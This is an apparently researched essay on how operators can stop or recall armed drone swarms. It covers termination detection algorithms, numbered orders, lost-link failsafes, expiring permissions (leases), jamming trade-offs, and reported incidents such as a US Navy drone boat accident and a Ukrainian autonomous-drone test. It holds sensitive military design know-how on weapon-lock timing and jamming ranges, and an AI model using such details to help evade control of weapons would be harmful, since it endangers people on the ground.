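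Computer scientists call the task of ruling this out termination detection. *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms* (Matocha and Camp, 1998) sets out the standard model, in which a process is the program running on one machine. Only active processes can send work. An active process can become idle at any time, but an idle one becomes active again only when it receives work. Under these rules, the work is over exactly when every process is idle and no work message is in transit. The operator who polled the quadcopters checked whether they were idle, but not whether any work messages were in transit.

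Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved the problem for work that starts from a single machine and spreads to others. A machine must send back one signal for every work message it receives. It can send most of these signals at any time, but it must hold back one to the machine that first gave it work. It may send this last signal only when it is idle and has received a signal for every message it sent. The machines still involved therefore form a tree, linked by unanswered messages, with the starting machine at its root. In the example, number 80 could not have reported that it was finished until number 5 had dealt with the new target and answered. Dijkstra and Scholten prove that the starting machine receives its last signal only after all the work has ended, and within a bounded number of steps.

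An operator could collect confirmations of a stop order through the leaders of ten squads. Each leader replies only when its own weapon is locked and all nine of its followers have confirmed, so the operator's station has to receive ten replies instead of 100. But if the enemy has shot down one follower, its leader never replies, and the operator learns nothing about the squad's nine surviving members. The leader should therefore, after a timeout, send a list of the units that have confirmed.

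Mattern (1987) based the solutions in *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* on counting messages. If the swarm has sent 5,000 messages in total and received 5,000, none is still in transit. But the counts come from different moments and can match by accident, so a careful method repeats the count and accepts the result only if nothing has changed. Matocha and Camp describe another approach, in which the whole computation starts with a total credit of one. Each work message carries a fraction of the sender's credit, and each process gives up its share when it becomes idle. When a single process holds all the credit and is idle, the work is over. If a message is lost along with its credit, the total never returns to one and the operator never receives confirmation, which for a swarm of weapons is safer than a false confirmation.

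Lost messages can undermine all three methods. Koo and Toueg (1987), in *Effects of Message Loss on Distributed Termination*, note that designers of many fault-tolerant protocols assume that only the processors fail. This is a poor assumption for a swarm because its radio links may fail far more often than its computers. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal (2006), in *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures*, show that when computers can crash and restart, their version of termination detection is impossible without a failure detector that can predict the future. If a quadcopter's computer has crashed, nobody can say whether the quadcopter will restart and resume its attack. Designers can avoid the need to predict this by making every computer start up with the weapon locked.

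Another limit of the standard model is that an idle process starts again only when it receives a message. An armed quadcopter might also start again because its camera detects a vehicle or because a ten-minute hold has run out, and counting messages would not reveal either. The methods work for a swarm only if the stop order switches off these triggers too.

### An old order that arrives late

At 12:00:00 the operator sends an order to attack the fifth vehicle. Number 30 is behind a ridge, so number 12 stores the order to deliver later. At 12:00:03 the operator sees civilians near the vehicle and orders all units to lock their weapons. Number 30 has just come out from behind the ridge. It receives the stop order directly, locks its weapon and confirms. Two seconds later number 12 comes within radio range of number 30 and delivers the stored attack order. If number 30's software carries out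 whichever order arrived last, it unlocks the weapon and attacks, while the operator's screen still shows it as stopped.

Numbering the orders prevents a delayed attack order from overriding the stop order. If the attack order is number 41 and the stop order is number 42, the software on unit 30 stores 42 as the highest order number it has received and rejects order 41 if it arrives afterward. Receiving order 42 more than once does no harm.

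The quadcopters also send each other targets, and the operator does not number those messages, so each one should carry the number of the latest order its sender has received from the operator. If quadcopter 80 has missed the stop, order 42, and sends quadcopter 30 a target under order 41, quadcopter 30's software rejects it. The rejection can include a copy of order 42, so that quadcopter 80 receives the stop too.

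Having units reject older orders can also cause harm. Suppose the operator sends stop order 42, then order 43 for the quadcopters to climb to 100 metres. If a unit receives order 43 first, its software will reject the stop order as out of date and leave the weapon live. Every order should therefore repeat what the weapon must do. Order 43 would then read "climb to 100 metres, weapon locked", and a unit that never received order 42 would still lock its weapon.

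Numbering the orders can also go wrong. If a quadcopter's computer restarts and loses its memory, it may accept order 41 again, unless it saved the number in permanent storage or keeps its weapon locked until a new order arrives. A number stored in one byte has only 256 possible values, so the order after 255 is number 0, which looks older. *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment*, a textbook chapter on message delivery between computers that may crash, covers ways to work with a finite set of message identifiers, as well as a method based on clocks. But if orders carry timestamps instead of numbers and a second control station's clock is ten seconds slow, its stop order may carry an earlier time than the attack order it is meant to cancel, and the units will reject it.

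### The drone boat that capsized its support boat

A US Navy test in 2025 shows how a single message can restart a machine that people nearby believe is inactive. On 23 June, in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina in California, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of the harbour when the drone accelerated past it and capsized it, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident. The Navy command in charge said that the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but didn't answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

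The most detailed account is in *Project Maven* (Manson, 2026), a book about the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces the passage. The drone boats left the dock with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off, and it was supposed to stay off until they were well out to sea. Then one boat, running L3Harris software, lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, and the software was set to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. But the boat was still tied to its towboat and could not get away. It sped up and slowed down, swung back and forth across the towboat's bow and capsized it.

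The drone then turned back and sped towards the overturned boat, for reasons nobody has explained. The captain of another towboat steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled him out about three minutes after the drone first moved. The captain of the capsized boat had no way to take control of the drone he was towing.

Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator was not one of its employees. Disabling the lock would only have allowed autonomy mode to start, so it doesn't explain why the mode, as Manson writes, "had somehow turned on". The Navy's statement mentions a command that started the engine, but doesn't make clear what turned on autonomy mode either.

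Numbered orders would not have prevented the accident. The message was new and came from a real operator, so the boat's software would still have accepted it. After the accident, the boats got a physical button that blocks accidental commands of this kind and a prominent display of their current mode. The display gives a towboat captain evidence that does not depend on someone on the dock.

A similar button would suit quadcopters that have landed after a stop. The software could block every order to take off or unlock the weapon until someone pressed a button on the aircraft, so that a late message or a mistake at the control station could not restart it. The button would not help with hovering quadcopters, which have to remain under radio control so that they can land.

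## What stops a unit that hears nothing?

If a quadcopter flies behind a ridge just before the operator orders a stop, only an instruction stored on board before take-off can stop it. A button on the aircraft only keeps a landed quadcopter on the ground, and numbered orders help only once an order arrives.

The stored instruction can treat silence in one of two ways. Under a continue default, the unit carries out its last orders until new ones arrive, so it stays armed if a stop command is lost. Under a stop default, the unit may act only while it keeps receiving messages to go on, so a lost message can make it quit when nobody wanted it to. The Army's kill switch, which leaves a drone's power on when the link fails, uses a continue default.

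A designer can also choose separately for flight and for the weapon, so that a cut-off quadcopter locks its weapon but flies on.

### What ordinary drones do when the link fails

Most drones are set to do something between carrying on and shutting down when they lose contact. *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, part of the manual for the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, lists the options in order of severity: do nothing, warn the operator, hold position, return, land, stop the motors, and "flight termination", which sets every output to a preset value and can release a parachute. If two failures call for different actions, the autopilot takes the more severe one. None of these actions locks a weapon, so an armed drone would need another setting to do that.

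A drone starts its chosen action some time after the link fails. Under manual control, it keeps flying with the pilot's last stick position until a timeout has passed, and by default it then holds for a while so that someone can step in. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres during a three-second timeout, and it also needs room to brake. PX4's formula for the nominal stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that adds another 40 metres.

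A drone that hovers after losing contact with its operator stays near where the link dropped, but only while its battery lasts. According to *data link loss failsafe trigger*, a page in drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, a drone with this setting hovers until its low-battery failsafe takes over. The page also warns that many local rules require the drone to return instead.

Returning is harder for a swarm than for a single drone. If 100 quadcopters lose the same link and head for the same launch point, they need separate heights and landing places. They also need working navigation to get there. If an autonomous drone running PX4 loses its satellite position as well as the link, it tries to return, lands where it is if it can't, and descends if it has no position estimate at all. A jammer that blocks both the radio link and satellite navigation could therefore cause all 100 drones to land in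 unplanned places.

*GCS Failsafe*, from the manual for ArduPilot, another common autopilot, describes an option that lets a copter continue its automatic mission after losing contact with its ground station. This is sensible for a drone photographing fields, but with the same option, a drone on an attack mission would continue the attack.

One aircraft can have different defaults for different links. According to ArcSky's *X55 Public Knowledge Base*, the X55 drone returns if it loses the pilot's hand controller, but its response to losing the ground station is off by default. PX4 has a setting that makes a drone ignore the loss of manual control while it is in an automatic mode, intended partly for people who fly several drones from one ground station. A separate setting covers loss of the ground station. A description of how a swarm responds to a lost link therefore has to cover each link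 and each flight mode.

*Coordinating Large-Scale Robot Networks with Motion and Communication Uncertainties for Logistics Applications* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise between continuing and stopping for warehouse robots. A robot that loses contact follows its planned path for at most K more steps and then waits. The controller works out how far the robot could get in K steps, closes that area to other robots and halts any already inside it. Most dropouts end within those few steps, so they barely affect traffic. The method works because the controller knows the robot's path and its step limit. The operator of the 100 quadcopters could use it only if each cut-off unit also had such a limit.

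### The robot that kept its last command

*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Bremers and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that could keep driving after they lost contact with their operators. Hidden researchers used Wi-Fi to drive two robotic rubbish bins around public squares in New York. They had to hold down a button to make a robot move, and releasing the button stopped the motors. In early tests, however, a robot could drive out of range just before the stop command reached it. Its motor controller then kept carrying out the last message it had received, which was an order to drive. Changing the software at the researchers' end could not help, because nothing they sent arrived.

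The researchers fixed this with a watchdog timer on the motor controller board. A watchdog is a countdown that restarts with every incoming signal and triggers a shutdown if it reaches zero. Their system sent commands continuously, even when the command was to stand still, and the board cut the motors after one second without a command. The robots then stayed locked until someone reset them.

A rubbish bin that loses power stands still, but a quadcopter falls, so it would be better for a quadcopter's watchdog to lock the weapon than to cut the motors. In a swarm, it also matters which signals restart the countdown. If any message will do, 20 quadcopters that drift out of the operator's range together can keep each other's watchdogs running with their own heartbeats, even if none has received a message from a person for ten minutes. The signal that restarts the countdown therefore has to be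 one that only the operator's station can issue.

### How an expiring permission works

An expiring permission can stop a unit that hears nothing, because the unit's authority to act ends at a set time unless the operator renews it. Computer scientists call this a lease. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed it for office computers that kept local copies of files from a shared server. Before a file could be changed, the server had to make sure that no computer was still using the old copy, but it could not reach a computer that had crashed or lost its connection.

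The server attaches a lease to each copy of a file, for example of ten seconds. A computer can reuse its copy during that time, but afterward it has to check with the server first. If someone wants to change the file in the meantime, the server requests approval from every leaseholder and waits until each has either approved or its lease has expired. An unreachable computer can therefore delay the change by ten seconds at most.

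For the quadcopters, the authority to use the weapon takes the place of the file:

1. At 12:00:00 the operator's station broadcasts a permission to use weapons until 12:01:00. Each quadcopter stores the end time, and its software refuses to release the weapon after that.
2. At 12:00:10 the station sends a renewal that moves the end time to 12:01:10, and it repeats this every ten seconds. A unit that misses one renewal keeps its earlier end time and may catch the next.
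3. At 12:00:15 the operator orders a stop. The station sends the stop command and also ceases to send renewals. Every unit that receives the command locks its weapon at once.
4. Number 37 is behind the ridge and receives nothing. The last renewal it received was the one sent at 12:00:10, so it locks its weapon at 12:01:10, 55 seconds after the operator's order.

The operator can now use the server's rule and count a unit as stopped once it has confirmed or its permission has expired. Number 37 does not need to reply, so its silence is much less of a problem than it was in a roll call. This depends on the timer and the lock on each quadcopter working, because a lease protects against lost messages and crashed computers but not against a unit that keeps operating past its deadline.

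Gray and Cheriton extended the idea for system files that every computer uses and hardly anyone changes. Their server renews the leases on those files for all computers with one periodic broadcast. To change a file, the server leaves its lease out of the next broadcast and waits for it to expire, so it doesn't have to contact each computer or handle many replies at once. An operator who stops units by no longer renewing their leases also needs no replies, which avoids the trouble the Army's kill switch had with eight at once.

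A single lease can also cover a group of files, such as one directory. In the swarm, the broadcast could list a separate permission for each of the eight vehicles. If the fifth turns out to be a coach, the station drops it from the list and keeps renewing the other seven permissions. Any quadcopter that wins the coach in a later auction then has no valid permission to attack it. This limits the replacement problem even if some units miss the cancellation message, though those units could still attack the coach until the old permission expires.

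Someone has to decide what triggers a renewal. If the station's software sends one automatically every ten seconds, a valid permission shows only that the station has power, and the operator might have fainted or walked away. Requiring the operator to hold down a button, like the one for the rubbish bins, would tie renewals to a person but wouldn't prove that the person is watching the screen. At the other extreme, a permission that nobody can renew is a time limit, like the one built into self-deactivating mines.

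### The latest possible stop

If the permission lasts L seconds, the clocks differ by at most ε seconds, and the unit needs s seconds to reach its safe state, the unit will stop no later than L + ε + s seconds after the station issues its last renewal.

L is 60 seconds in the example and makes up most of the total. The value of s depends on the safe state. Locking the weapon might take half a second. Braking from 20 metres a second to a hover takes four seconds at the deceleration used above, and landing from 100 metres at 2 metres a second takes another 50. With a clock error of one second, the weapon is locked within 61.5 seconds and the quadcopter is hovering within 65. If the swarm has to be hovering with its weapons locked when a truce begins at noon, the station must send its last renewal by 11:58:55.

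A diving quadcopter needs 2.8 seconds to swerve clear, as calculated earlier, and flies about 57 metres in that time. If its permission expires when it is closer than that to its target, it can't swerve in time. So before it comes within 57 metres, its software should check that the permission will last until impact, and break off the dive if it won't.

A slow clock matters more than a fast one. Gray and Cheriton point out that a leaseholder whose clock runs slow may keep using a lease that has expired on the server, while one with a fast clock only gives up its lease early. They propose that the holder shorten its own lease to allow for clock error and message delay. If every quadcopter took a second off its permission, none with a clock error of up to one second would stop late, and most would stop slightly early.

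Designers can state the permission as an end time, such as 12:01:00, or as a length, such as 60 seconds. An end time requires clocks that agree, while a length only requires each clock to run at roughly the right speed, which helps if the enemy is jamming satellite time signals. But if the length is counted from arrival, a late message can keep a unit armed too long. Suppose number 12 stores the renewal from 12:00:10 and delivers it to number 30 at 12:00:50. Number 30 would then stay armed until 12:01:50, 40 seconds too long. Two quadcopters behind the ridge could even stay armed indefinitely by passing one renewal back and forth. The software has to reject any renewal it has already used, and it needs some way to measure how old a message is.

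### How many units stop by mistake

Every lost renewal brings a healthy unit closer to an unwanted stop. Suppose each quadcopter misses 30% of renewals, and each miss is independent of its earlier misses and of the other quadcopters' misses. If a renewal is sent every ten seconds and each permission lasts 60 seconds, the permission ends after six losses in a row, because the sixth renewal would have arrived just in time to extend it.

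The chance of losing six particular renewals is 0.3⁶, or about one in 1,400. But a 30-minute flight has 180 renewals, and a run of six losses can begin with the first renewal or after any of the first 174, if that one got through. This gives 0.3⁶ × (1 + 174 × 0.7), or about 0.09, so roughly nine quadcopters in 100 will stop at some point without being told to. A quadcopter that really has been cut off can still fly 1.2 kilometres before its permission ends.

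A 120-second permission ends only after twelve losses in a row. With this setting, only one quadcopter stops by mistake in about 160 flights, but the distance doubles to 2.4 kilometres. The table gives the average number of quadcopters out of 100 that stop by mistake during a full flight, for several settings and loss rates.

| Permission | Renewal every | Losses in a row that end it | Wrong stops at 30% loss | At 50% loss | At 70% loss | Distance before it ends |
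|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 10 s | 3 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 0.6 km |
| 60 s | 10 s | 6 | 9 | 77 | 100 | 1.2 km |
| 90 s | 10 s | 9 | 0.2 | 16 | 91 | 1.8 km |
| 120 s | 10 s | 12 | 0.006 | 2 | 53 | 2.4 km |
| 60 s | 5 s | 12 | 0.01 | 4 | 79 | 1.2 km |

The last row looks like the best trade-off. If the station sends renewals every five seconds, a 60-second permission also survives eleven losses in a row, and the quadcopter still can't fly further than 1.2 kilometres. This doubles the renewal traffic, which adds little load to a direct broadcast but more to a mesh.

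These figures are too optimistic for every setting, because lost renewals come in bunches, as lost heartbeats do. A unit crossing a radio shadow 1.3 kilometres wide loses a 60-second permission whether the station sends six renewals in that time or sixty. More frequent renewals help against brief, random losses, but only a longer permission helps against long gaps.

Gray and Cheriton faced the same choice and could use a short lease. In their model, a ten-second lease was enough to cut checking traffic to a tenth of the level needed if computers asked every time, and a computer whose lease expired had to send at most one extra message. For a swarm, the effect of an expired permission depends on the safe state. If the quadcopter only locks its weapon, it flies on, and at 30% loss the next renewal unlocks it after 14 seconds on average. Nine such interruptions in a flight are a nuisance. If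 the quadcopter lands or destroys itself instead, the swarm loses nine aircraft. A short permission therefore works best with a mild, reversible stop.

### What sustained jamming does to these figures

A jammer that blocks every renewal stops the whole swarm in about a minute. Suppose each permission lasts 60 seconds, 30% of renewals were being lost before the jamming, and the jamming starts just after the station sends a renewal. About 70 of the quadcopters received that renewal and have 60 seconds left. Another 21 last received the one before and have 50 seconds, six have 40, and the remaining few have less or have already stopped. All will have locked their weapons after 60 seconds, plus the clock error and the time the lock takes.

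With a 120-second permission, the same thing happens a minute later, because the extra renewals fail too. If an enemy jams the whole area for more than two minutes on one flight in 50, an average of two quadcopters stop per flight, over 300 times the table's figure for a 120-second permission at 30% loss. A designer who tested the swarm only on a range without jamming would see almost none of these stops.

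Weaker jamming, which raises the loss rate without cutting the link completely, can also stop many units. With a 60-second permission, a 50% loss rate stops 77 quadcopters during the flight instead of nine, and a 70% loss rate stops nearly all of them.

A jammer that blocks the stop command also blocks the renewals, so it can delay the stop only until the swarm's current permission expires. This dependence on renewals is a serious weakness when the operator wants the attack to continue, because the enemy can end the attack by cutting the link. Whether a weapon ought to stop in that situation is a separate dispute.

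### Bombers that turned back without an order

The US Air Force made stopping the default for its nuclear bombers during the Cold War, under a procedure called "Fail Safe" and later "positive control". Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the procedure at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers. On an alert, crews flew towards their targets up to a point that varied by mission. If they reached it without coded orders to proceed, they had to fly home. Crews that received the order still had to check it with their base and complete further cross-checks.

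Positive control let commanders launch bombers on a doubtful warning without committing themselves to an attack. A bomber turned back unless it received an order to proceed, so one with a broken radio went home. If the crews had instead relied on a recall order, a single bomber that missed it could have started a nuclear war. The Air Force accepted the risk that some bombers would turn back in a real war because the order to proceed had not reached them.

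The crews' limit was a place on the map, while a lease sets a time. A line on the map would also stop a cut-off quadcopter whose clock is wrong, as long as its navigation works. The designers could draw the line 2 kilometres short of the eight vehicles and let no quadcopter cross it without a fresh order. But in Time's description the crews needed the order to go on only once, and the camera may reveal the coach after the quadcopters have crossed the line. A lease must be renewed every ten seconds, so it still limits them after they cross. The quadcopters could use both, with the line keeping cut-off units away from the target and the lease stopping those already past it.

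### Two dozen drone boats without a link

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off about two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats during a test, according to *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon's growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026). The boats were left bobbing off the California coast, and operations stopped for almost an hour. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment.

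It isn't clear whether the boats drifted because their designers had programmed them to stop when they lost the link, or because they had no instructions for that case. The two cases look the same from the shore. The difference would matter if the boats were armed, since a boat that is only waiting for its next command might still have a live weapon.

All the boats lost contact at the same moment, as the quadcopters would under a jammer, and no setting in the table above would have kept them working. However, waiting for the link to return is easier for boats. A boat drifting at half a metre a second moves less than 2 kilometres in an hour, and it can resume when the link returns. The quadcopters would have run out of charge within 30 minutes.

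The Navy had earlier warnings that the link was fragile. According to Reuters, a Navy safety report on tests in April 2025 found that Starlink struggled when many vehicles used it at once, and also found problems with radios and network equipment from two other suppliers. Further connection problems disrupted tests in the weeks before the August outage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap service available everywhere outweigh the risk of an outage. He may be right, but relying on the service makes it more important to choose what the boats do by default when they lose the link, because they will lose it again.

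### Bombs that fell on a preset location

A falling bomb can't hover, return or wait, so its default has to be a place to hit. Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme for weapons that coordinate with each other in flight, used such a default by accident in its first test on 15 December 2020. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), an F-16 released two modified Small Diameter Bombs, which began communicating with each other and detected a device jamming GPS. Following rules a planner had loaded beforehand, their software ranked the jammer below other targets and picked the two with the highest priority. But someone had loaded the wrong software, and the new target locations never reached the part of each bomb that steered it. Both bombs hit what AFRL calls a "fail-safe target location".

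Verbruggen (2021) wrote in *Drone swarms* that the mission failed because the bombs hit the wrong target. AFRL called the test an important step and praised the bombs' networking. The two accounts are compatible, because the bombs missed the targets they had chosen, but the fallback worked in that they landed at a place someone had picked in advance. AFRL (2021) reported a successful second test with four bombs that February. AFRL also said that a final test with six bombs in May met its objectives.

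The radio link between the bombs worked throughout, so a watchdog monitoring that link would not have detected the fault, which was between two components inside each bomb. The timer for the rubbish bins detected silence from any cause because it was on the board that drove the motors. On an armed quadcopter, the timer for the expiring permission should be just as close to the weapon lock, so that the weapon locks even if the fault lies between a working radio and the lock.

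The term "fail-safe" in AFRL's account may also be misleading. For Strategic Air Command, it meant that a bomber without orders went home with its bombs, but here it meant that the bombs exploded at an agreed spot. That spot is safe only if nobody is there when the bombs arrive. Staff can ensure this on a test range, but in a war, refugees might stop in a field that was empty when a planner chose it hours earlier.

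## Should a drone stop when the enemy can cut its link?

If every quadcopter locks its weapon when its permission expires, an enemy who jams the renewals can disarm the whole swarm in about a minute. The military case against stopping cut-off units starts from this weakness and has four steps:

1. Armed forces want swarms for battles in which the enemy will jam the operator's link.
2. If units stop when they lose the link, the enemy can stop the swarm by jamming.
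3. Armed forces must therefore let cut-off units fight on.
4. Nobody can recall a unit that fights on without a link.

Anyone who accepts all four claims has to accept weapons that nobody can recall. The claims about jamming are largely sound, but they don't show that cut-off units must fight on, because a unit has several options between stopping and choosing its own targets. Whether anyone can recall a cut-off unit also depends partly on whether it still listens for orders.

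### How far the link can be trusted

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the continuous link to a human operator the "one critical weakness" of today's uncrewed systems. In *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, Goncharuk (2025) wants the United States and its allies to move quickly to weapons that can perceive, decide and act without GPS or human supervision. Otherwise, he warns, they will field systems that "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) supports the claim about jamming, reporting that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control.

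However, jamming is only one of Ukraine's reasons for wanting autonomy. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* says that one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that many frontline units have little more than half their authorised strength. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to get operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and ultimately through full autonomy. Remote flying needs longer links, so the ministry presumably expects many of them to survive.

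Autonomy has its own weaknesses under attack. Aerotech News' *Supervised autonomy the goal in Army aviation, says major general* (2017) reported that Major General Bill Gayler, who commanded the US Army's aviation centre, gave electronic warfare as a reason against full autonomy because he expected that machines might be unable to navigate or find targets. Better onboard guidance has since weakened his point. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, cites Bloomberg on drones that resist jamming and can hit command posts up to 150 kilometres behind the front. But an enemy can still use decoys against cameras it cannot jam, and ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that reliance on autonomy gives the enemy something new to attack, for example by corrupting the data from which the software learns or by feeding its sensors deceptive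 inputs.

According to Verbruggen, swarms pose a further difficulty because decentralised ones cope best with disrupted communications but are less predictable than centralised ones. She also cites researchers who think it might be hard to abort the mission of a swarm that behaves dangerously, even without jamming. She was writing in 2019, when most evidence came from simulations and laboratories, so her warning is a reason to test swarms under jamming before letting them fight on without a link.

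### What the jammer has to cover

An enemy may be able to protect the eight vehicles with a jammer beside them, without jamming the whole battlefield, provided that the jammer reaches far enough. If a quadcopter receives a 60-second permission just as it enters the jammed zone, it can fly another 1.2 kilometres before its weapon locks, so a jammer with a radius of 800 metres would not save the vehicles.

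With 120-second permissions, the enemy would have to jam out to twice that distance, which takes four times the power in open air. Longer permissions make the drones much harder to stop by jamming, and still prevent any unit from fighting on indefinitely. But they also give a quadcopter that misses a cancellation more time to reach the coach.

Jamming also has drawbacks for the enemy, because a jammer's signal reveals its position to anyone with a direction finder and may interfere with the enemy's own radios. If the quadcopters only lock their weapons, they can resume the attack when the jamming ends, but the enemy can keep the jammer running until the quadcopters' batteries run out. A powerful enough jammer could well defeat an attack by this swarm if the attack depends on renewals. That does not settle whether the units should be allowed to choose their own targets.

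### Flying on with the weapon locked

Instead of fighting on, a drone that loses its link could lock only its weapon and keep moving and sensing. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes a DARPA exercise at Fort Knox in which four ground vehicles moved and detected targets autonomously but could fire only when a person told them to. The exercise shows that this arrangement is workable, although the article doesn't mention jamming.

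A quadcopter with its link cut and its weapon locked could keep searching, then leave the jammed zone and transmit what it had found. The military objection is that this information may arrive too late, after the target vehicle has driven away. A loitering munition that is not allowed to strike is even less useful, since it can do little but circle until it crashes or is shot down. In both cases, the jamming has protected the target.

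A drone that keeps flying after losing its link can be dangerous even if it isn't allowed to attack. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia by mistake, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek summary of a Financial Times report. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano* mentions confusion caused by Russian jamming as one possible explanation. If so, the drones had lost their way as well as their link, and a rule about their weapons would have done little to protect people on the ground.

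### Finishing an attack that a person has approved

A more permissive rule would let a cut-off unit finish attacking a target that a person had already approved, but not start another attack. The 2012 edition of the Pentagon's directive set the same limit. Under this rule, a jammer beside the target could no longer end the attack by cutting the link on the unit's final approach.

Ukrainian officers describe a similar practice as normal. In РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, Major Danylo Polozhukhno says current drones can lock onto a target and follow it over the last metres, while a person gives the final command to strike.

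The drawback for the attacker is that the swarm cannot strike anything it finds after losing the link. Approvals also go out of date. If the operator approves a strike on a vehicle when the quadcopter is 300 metres away, the impact comes 15 seconds later. From 2 kilometres away, it comes 100 seconds later, which is long enough for a school bus to stop alongside the vehicle. Designers could make approvals lapse after, say, 30 seconds, which would limit the final unsupervised flight to 600 metres.

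The software also has to keep tracking the right vehicle. If the approved lorry drives behind a barn and another lorry comes out, a quadcopter that follows the second one is attacking a target that nobody approved. Smoke, dust and rows of similar vehicles make this more likely. Because the rule depends on accurate tracking, anyone who relies on it needs error rates measured in those conditions, which an officer's description of normal practice doesn't provide.

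Some writers would let commanders approve an area instead of a particular target. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* gives the example of an order to identify and destroy targets in a defined area where there are no civilians. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* argues that commanders already decide how freely human crews may fire, and that a commander who does the same for autonomous weapons is responsible for the consequences in the same way. But holding the commander responsible afterwards doesn't protect refugees who enter the area after the order is given. A human crew that saw them could decide to hold fire, while a quadcopter that has lost its link can't be told they are there and can hold fire only if its software recognises them.

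### A renewal signal is easier to get through than video

Jamming that blocks video may not block a signal that carries much less data. If the operator's station sends the whole swarm one 64-byte renewal every ten seconds, it sends about 51 bits a second. A video stream might need 2 million, about 39,000 times as many. A transmitter that sends fewer bits at the same power can put more energy into each one, so in the ideal case a jammer would need 39,000 times as much power to block the renewal as to block the video.

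This comparison leaves out the jammer's position. Jamming affects the receiver, which is the operator's station for the video and the quadcopter for the renewal. In the earlier example, the quadcopter was 4 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer, and the noise reached it 16 times stronger than the operator's signal. If that jammer is directly beyond the quadcopter, it is 5 kilometres from the operator's station, where the video arrives about 1.6 times stronger than the noise. The renewal therefore starts with a 25-fold disadvantage, which reduces its overall advantage from 39,000 to about 1,600.

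Real radios would achieve less than calculated, and a low data rate doesn't guarantee that a signal will get through jamming. GPS satellites send their navigation data at only 50 bits a second, yet jammers regularly block it because the signal is very faint at the ground. The operator's transmitter is far closer than a satellite, but the enemy can bring up a stronger jammer. The calculation explains why renewals might still get through after the video has failed, but only trials against realistic jammers can show for how long and at what distance.

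Even if the renewal signals get through, the operator is sending them without seeing anything. The operator can stop the swarm by withholding the next renewal if headquarters calls off the attack, but can't notice that the fifth vehicle is a coach. ARI doubts that supervision would achieve much even with pictures, because operators who are short of time and trust the machine too much end up approving whatever it proposes.

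### The reported test near Bakhmut

A test that became public in June 2026 reportedly went further than any of these compromises. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy press event. He said that two years earlier, ten quadcopters had flown 3 to 5 kilometres to a designated section of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, which took about ten minutes. The drones then switched to a "Terminator" mode, he said, and searched for targets and attacked whatever they found.

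Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes a source as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all". Pilots later sent other drones to inspect the area and concluded that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy alone and that Kyiv has not confirmed it. He was not present. According to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*, he said that a Ukrainian military unit had carried out the test. There is no recording of the attack. The pilots inferred what happened from what they found afterwards, on a heavily contested front where other weapons could also have killed the soldiers. Reports also differ on whose drones they were. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian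 Soldiers* describes them as Kokhanovskyy's, while РБК-Україна reports that Aero Center had no connection with the test.

The ten drones were also probably not a swarm in the sense used here. Small Wars Journal calls them a swarm, but РБК-Україна says they operated in radio silence. Unless they coordinated by watching one another, they were searching the same ground independently.

Главком reports that the operators saw no video and could not intervene, which is the only statement in the reports that bears on recall. If so, nobody could have called the drones back once they had switched modes. It is unclear whether the crew could still have turned them round during the ten-minute approach, whether the mode ended after a set time, or what happened to all ten drones. They reportedly hit about three targets, so several may have struck the same target, missed, crashed, or come down with live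 explosives on board.

Kokhanovskyy says that Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, which is why the technology was not used more widely. According to Small Wars Journal, he thinks the ban should change and says that officials are talking with companies about relaxing it. Yet the air-defence system he is now building, with 64 interceptor drones and a crew of two, keeps a person at the last step. Polozhukhno, who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit does not use drones that select and strike targets without an operator. Anthony King of the University of Exeter sees a military advantage in this restraint because he considers human control more effective at this stage of the war.

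### A ceasefire that the drone doesn't hear about

A drone that keeps attacking when its link is jammed may also keep attacking after a ceasefire. Suppose a truce begins at noon. A quadcopter that took off at 11:50 and lost its link at 11:52 has enough charge to attack until 12:20. If the link stays down, the drone receives no signal that the truce has begun.

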